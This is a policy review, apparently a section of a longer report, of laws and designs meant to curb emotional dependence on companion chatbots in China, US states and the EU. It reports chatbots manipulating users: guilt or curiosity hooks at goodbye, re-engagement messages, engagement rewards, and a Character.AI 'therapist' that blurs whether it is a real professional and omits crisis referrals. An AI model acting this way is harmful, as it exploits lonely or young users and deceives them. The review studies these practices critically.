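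A company could instead close a product to newcomers first and give existing users an end date. The number of attached users would stop growing, and those who remained would have time to leave in their own way. No one appears to have tested this, or measured whether Character.AI's two-hour limit made the ban easier for teenagers.

New Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on 15 July 2026. Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, reports that two large chatbots dropped their companion features that day. Alibaba's Qwen shut its companions down at once. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them, though some users doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew. This unplanned difference may allow a useful comparison, because researchers could still ask both groups of users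 how lonely they are, how they sleep and whether they have found another companion.

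## Laws and design changes meant to limit dependence

China's rules include a general ban on inducing emotional dependence. US states have mostly named particular behaviours or required particular notices, and their stricter limits protect only minors.

State laws range from requiring notices and crisis plans to banning certain features for minors. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) mainly requires notices and a plan for users in crisis. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) adds a requirement that companies take reasonable measures to protect minors from eight listed manipulative techniques. New York already required notices and crisis plans for users of all ages. In October 2026, its governor signed *S. 9051--B* (2026), which bars companies from offering minors twelve listed "unsafe" features.

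| Practice | California (SB 243) | Washington | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting users to return | No limit | Bars prompts to return for support or company (minors) | Doesn't name them, but bars emotional appeals (minors) |
| Guilt at a goodbye | No limit | Bars it (minors) | Bars emotional appeals (minors) |
| Unpredictable rewards | Dropped from the bill | Doesn't name them | Doesn't name them |
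| Claiming to be human | Requires a notice if users could be misled, and always for known minors | Bars it (everyone) | Bars it (minors) and requires a notice (everyone) |
| Claiming to have feelings | No limit | Bars romance and distress at a goodbye (minors) | Bars it (minors) |
| Crisis referrals | Requires them | Requires them | Requires them |

Washington's law and New York's new law take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effects. For now, the case for each depends on research into the practice it restricts.

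### Prompts to return

Washington comes closest to regulating re-engagement notifications. For minors, it restricts "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship", as well as statements suggesting that the user needs to come back often. A notification saying "I miss you" would clearly count, but an alert about new clothes for the companion might not, even though it leads to the same chat. Oregon also restricts manipulative engagement techniques, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

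New York's new law doesn't mention notifications, but several of its limits could apply to them. A chatbot may not make emotional appeals to a minor, ask unprompted questions about the minor's feelings, or use personal matters that the minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Together, these limits would rule out a message such as "Are you still upset with your mum?" However, the law covers what a chatbot produces "during" an interaction with a user, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a message to someone who has closed the app.

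Some companies send re-engagement messages even to people who have described serious trouble. DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo, and the European consumer group BEUC tested three chatbots for six weeks in the winter of 2025–26. The testers played three invented users in unscripted chats of about half an hour. Mark wanted a girlfriend and used Replika, Maya described violence at home to a "therapist" character on Character.AI, and Anna, a minor, used Snapchat's My AI. Character.AI sent reminder emails and follow-up messages after inactivity. Each persona used only one app, so the tests can show what an app did but are a poor basis for ranking the three.

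Experiments with health apps show that notifications lead people to open the apps, so a ban would probably reduce chatbot use somewhat. Nobody has shown that a ban would improve teenagers' sleep or make them less lonely. It could also stop messages that some of them would welcome, such as the questions about upcoming events that students in the *ComPeer* trial liked.

### Guilt and delay at the goodbye

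Washington bars chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. This rule fits the needy pleas in the farewell audit very well, but it fits the curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") much less well because the hook expresses no distress. A regulator could turn to the law's ban on statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", but would have to show that the hook was designed to do so, which is hard when a language model may have produced it without any instruction.

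The law therefore deals best with the tactics that users already resent. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the hook kept people in the chat longest and was the only tactic that did not make them want to quit the app. A company loses little by dropping a plea that annoys its customers, but it loses more by dropping the hook. De Freitas told Karpas that regulators may want to define which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

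The evidence for restricting chatbots from pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye is fairly strong if the aim is to let people leave when they want to. People left sooner after a polite farewell than after any of the manipulative ones. All the participants were adults, though, and Washington's rule protects only minors.

### Rewards and levels

The California Assembly's *SB 243*, a bill analysis from July 2025, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The marked-up text in the California Legislature's *SB 243* shows that legislators later replaced this clause with a requirement for a notice that the chatbot is artificial. They also removed a requirement for independent audits. The California Office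 of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) describes the changes as significantly narrowing the bill.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had argued that the limit on rewards restricted speech. It said that US constitutional law would require the state to have a compelling reason for the limit and to draw it narrowly. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify keeping these features from everyone, including adults. Trade associations also opposed the bill, so this argument may not be why it changed.

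The group had a point about the evidence. Unpredictable rewards keep gamblers playing, but no trial described so far has tested whether they make users of companion apps dependent. The clause's ban on encouraging any increase in use was also much broader than its ban on unpredictable rewards. In tests by the law clinic and BEUC, Replika gave points for every message, and more for longer and bolder ones. Those rewards were predictable, so only the broader ban would have covered them. But that ban could also have covered a wellness app that reminds people to do a breathing exercise.

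Washington bars chatbots from asking minors for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Its list of banned practices doesn't mention daily rewards or relationship levels, but the list gives examples, and a court could extend it. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that California banned addictive features for users under 16 in September 2026, but only on social media platforms.

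### Claims to be human or to have feelings

SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was, and always requires this for users the company knows are minors. Washington also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks.

The difference matters because a chatbot can contradict the notice. Character.AI displayed a disclaimer under the text box throughout Maya's chats, but the "therapist" avoided saying clearly that it was an AI. It also alternated between claiming and denying that it was a real professional.

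Under New York's new law, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it feels emotions or has a personal relationship with them, flatter them, or present anything as its own opinion. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives this approach some support, because chatbot versions that expressed simulated feelings caused more separation distress than cold ones. But the warm and cold versions differed in several ways, all the participants were adults, and their emotional health was the same whichever version they used.

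There is less evidence for the limit on memory. In the same trial, access to notes from earlier chats had little effect on attachment. The limit could also do harm, because a chatbot that can't use earlier conversations can't take into account that a teenager talked about suicide the day before.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. That makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a pupil "I think your essay is very good" has arguably offered both an opinion and flattery.

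### Reminders and session limits

Reminders are the most common measure. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often the states required them by mid-2026.

| Who must see a reminder | States |
|---|---|
| All users, every three hours | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Only minors, every three hours | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Adults every three hours, minors every hour | Connecticut, Washington |

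Suppose a 15-year-old chats continuously from 8 pm to 11:30 pm, and the company knows her age. In Washington she sees a notice at the start and at 9, 10 and 11 pm. In California the first recurring reminder appears at 11 pm. California's reminder must also suggest a break, while Washington's only has to state that the chatbot is artificial. New York's older law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), requires a notice at the start, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours.

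A three-hour reminder will mostly reach unusually heavy users. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour a day. Unusually heavy users may be the right group to reach, because the delusional conversations described earlier were often very long.

It is less clear that a reminder would help those users. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told Karpas that nearly everyone knows when they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how the brain responds. Consistent with her view, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and many were still sad to stop. A notice can correct the false belief that a chatbot is human, but most attachment to chatbots doesn't seem to depend on that belief.

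A reminder might even hurt a lonely person. Someone who has just described a terrible day could take "you are not communicating with a human" to mean that nobody is there, though it might also prompt them to call a friend. The closest evidence comes from the 15-minute experiment with Jessie, in which people who knew Jessie was a chatbot got about two-thirds as much relief from loneliness as those who believed it was a person. But the groups were small, and being told once at the start differs from being interrupted during a painful conversation.

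Companies could test the effects of reminders at little cost by randomly varying what users see. Some users would see a reminder that the chatbot is artificial, some a suggestion to take a break, and others no message. The company would then compare how soon users in each group stopped chatting and how lonely they felt the next day. Researchers would need to study the effects separately in people with delusions about a conscious machine, since these users hold a false belief about the chatbot itself.

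Actual limits on time are rarer. China's draft rules of December 2025 called for a break reminder after two hours of continuous use. California's September 2026 package includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Character.AI set a two-hour daily limit for teenagers before it ended their open-ended chats. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and later added parental controls that can block a teenager's access at certain hours. Blocking late-night use should protect sleep more directly than a notice does, unless the teenager opens another app or an account the parents don't know about.

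Research gives only indirect support for any particular limit on daily use. People who use chatbots more tend to be worse off, but mostly in studies where they chose how much to use them, so heavier use may not be the cause. In Kraut and Yang's trial, the ChatGPT users who became less lonely gave up AI altogether for two weeks, so the trial can't show whether one hour a day is safer than two.

### Crisis referrals

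All the state laws that MultiState compared require a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a service such as a crisis line. New York's law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts. Washington's law also covers eating disorders, and the laws in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover threats to other people.

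The law clinic and BEUC found large differences in practice. Replika sent international helplines when the tester confirmed suicidal thoughts. My AI also offered crisis resources, though it sometimes ended a conversation abruptly while the user was still distressed. The Character.AI "therapist" recognised abuse and used the right terms for it, but did not refer Maya to emergency help, even when she mentioned suicidal thoughts or violence towards a child. It also assured her that their conversations would stay confidential.

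A missing referral is worth fixing without waiting for a trial. But a referral may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told the teenager in the Raine case to seek help. Washington will require companies to publish how many referrals they made in the previous year, and California will collect similar counts from July 2027. These numbers will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in danger, that the software has become better at detecting them, or that it raises more false alarms. The counts also won't show whether anyone called the helpline.

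### General bans on manipulation and dependence

A list of banned behaviours always leaves some out. The European Union and China have tried broader wording, which has problems of its own.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. According to the law clinic and BEUC, the European Commission's guidelines interpret "purposefully" by the product's intended use, not the developer's private aims. Under the guidelines, psychological harm counts if it is significant, but loneliness or grief alone does not make someone legally vulnerable.

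If a companion chatbot begged a lonely man of 30 to stay each night, a regulator would have to show that the pleas were manipulative, that they changed his behaviour, and that they caused him significant harm. The farewell experiments help to show the first two, but research has not established the third for ordinary users. The law clinic and BEUC object that this threshold allows manipulation up to a certain point, and want the Act to recognise dependence as a harm in its own right.

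European regulators have had more success with privacy law. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for failings that included weak age checks and processing personal data without a proper legal basis. The authority didn't have to prove that anyone had become dependent on the chatbot.

The planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law, could restrict designs directly. The law clinic and BEUC want it to ban features designed to be addictive, personalisation that exploits users, and AI that poses as a licensed professional. Regulators would then no longer have to prove harm for each app, but legislators would have to define "addictive" to cover guilt-tripping messages from companion chatbots without also covering streaks in language-learning apps.

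Under China's rules, chatbot services may not "induce emotional dependence or addiction" or damage users' real relationships, according to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. The rules also restrict AI romances involving children and require safety evaluations. They focus on the result, but a company can't easily tell whether its chatbot made someone dependent or whether that person was already lonely, so withdrawing the feature may be the safest response. That may be why Qwen and Doubao dropped their AI companions on the day the rules took effect.

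The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they profit from engagement and test for harm to children. The inquiry doesn't itself restrict any product. States have used existing consumer laws more forcefully. Levy reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults.

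### Which users the rules reach

Most limits on manipulation depend on knowing which users are children. When the law clinic's testers gave an age below the minimum, Character.AI and My AI refused to open an account. Both then accepted the same email address with an older age, though Character.AI required the testers to take an extra step or clear their browser data. Replika blocked the address. When the testers hinted in conversation that they were younger than they had declared, Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18, while the other two continued the conversation.

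Washington's stricter rules apply if a company knows that a user is a minor or aims the product at minors, so a teenager who lies about her age may not be covered. New York's new law closes much of this gap by letting a company accept a user's stated age only when the user claims to be under 18. Otherwise, the company must use a reasonable method to check. It must offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

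The laws also differ on whether they cover general-purpose assistants, which most adults use when they seek emotional support from AI. Many states exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, according to MultiState. New York's new law covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. This broader coverage fits how people use chatbots, but it also applies rules about flattery and personal opinions to homework helpers.

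### The case against restriction

The therapist TechRadar interviewed about China's rules said that being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful. Research partly supports this, since people felt less lonely right after talking to Jessie, and some of the students surveyed by Maples and colleagues credited Replika with stopping a suicide attempt. Someone with no one else to talk to could lose a great deal if a companion disappeared or its replies became less warm.

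The Business Council of New York State warned in May that the state's chatbot bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Common Sense Media, which backed the bill, replied that companies should stop using children as "guinea pigs".

Some clinicians worry more about the comfort chatbots provide. *Heart meets bot* (Yan, 2026) describes a 15-year-old patient at a Beijing hospital who kept mentioning a friend she couldn't live without, which turned out to be a chatbot. Xu Gaoyang, a psychotherapist there, has seen a noticeable increase in adolescents who rely too much on AI conversations. In a Chinese survey of 8,563 pupils, 21.5% of those who used AI said they would rather talk to it than to real people. Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, argues that instant replies and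 unconditional acceptance easily foster dependence.

These observations show that comfort and reliance can come from the same qualities in a chatbot, so a rule meant to reduce reliance may also reduce comfort. They don't show that the chatbots made the young people's mental health worse, because a therapist sees only those who need treatment, and a pupil who prefers AI may have nobody kind to talk to.

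The objection that restrictions take away comfort is strongest against bans on whole products and weakest against narrow limits on behaviour. A chatbot that stops pleading with users at bedtime can still support them. New York's new law falls between the two. It lets a chatbot answer a teenager sympathetically, but the chatbot can't ask how she is feeling unless she raises it first, and a shy child may need that question to start talking.

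### Quieter designs

Companies can reduce pressure on users without removing support, for example by leaving notifications off until the user asks for them or by delivering them in batches. In the phone experiment by Fitz and colleagues, three batches a day worked better than ordinary delivery or no notifications. A companion app could let the user choose one check-in a day at a fixed time. This would keep a message some people value, but nobody has shown that it would reduce dependence on a companion.

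Neutral goodbyes have been tested more directly. Flourish already lets users leave without pressure, and Jessie's polite farewells rarely kept anyone in the chat. Neutral goodbyes slightly reduce engagement for the company and have no obvious downside for users.

Prompts towards human contact are harder to get right. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other sources of support. In October 2025 OpenAI added respect for users' real-world relationships to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The *CoMPASS* test gives a rough idea of how models behave in practice. Models from both companies scored near the bottom of its scale for encouraging attachment, though the scores can't show how much the documents contributed.

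Telling users to see their friends may also achieve little, especially if they have none. Specific help looks more promising. In the experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. If a user has been avoiding her sister, a companion chatbot could help her write the first message and then leave her to send it. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some users such help and counting how often people in each group spoke to someone they knew over the following month.
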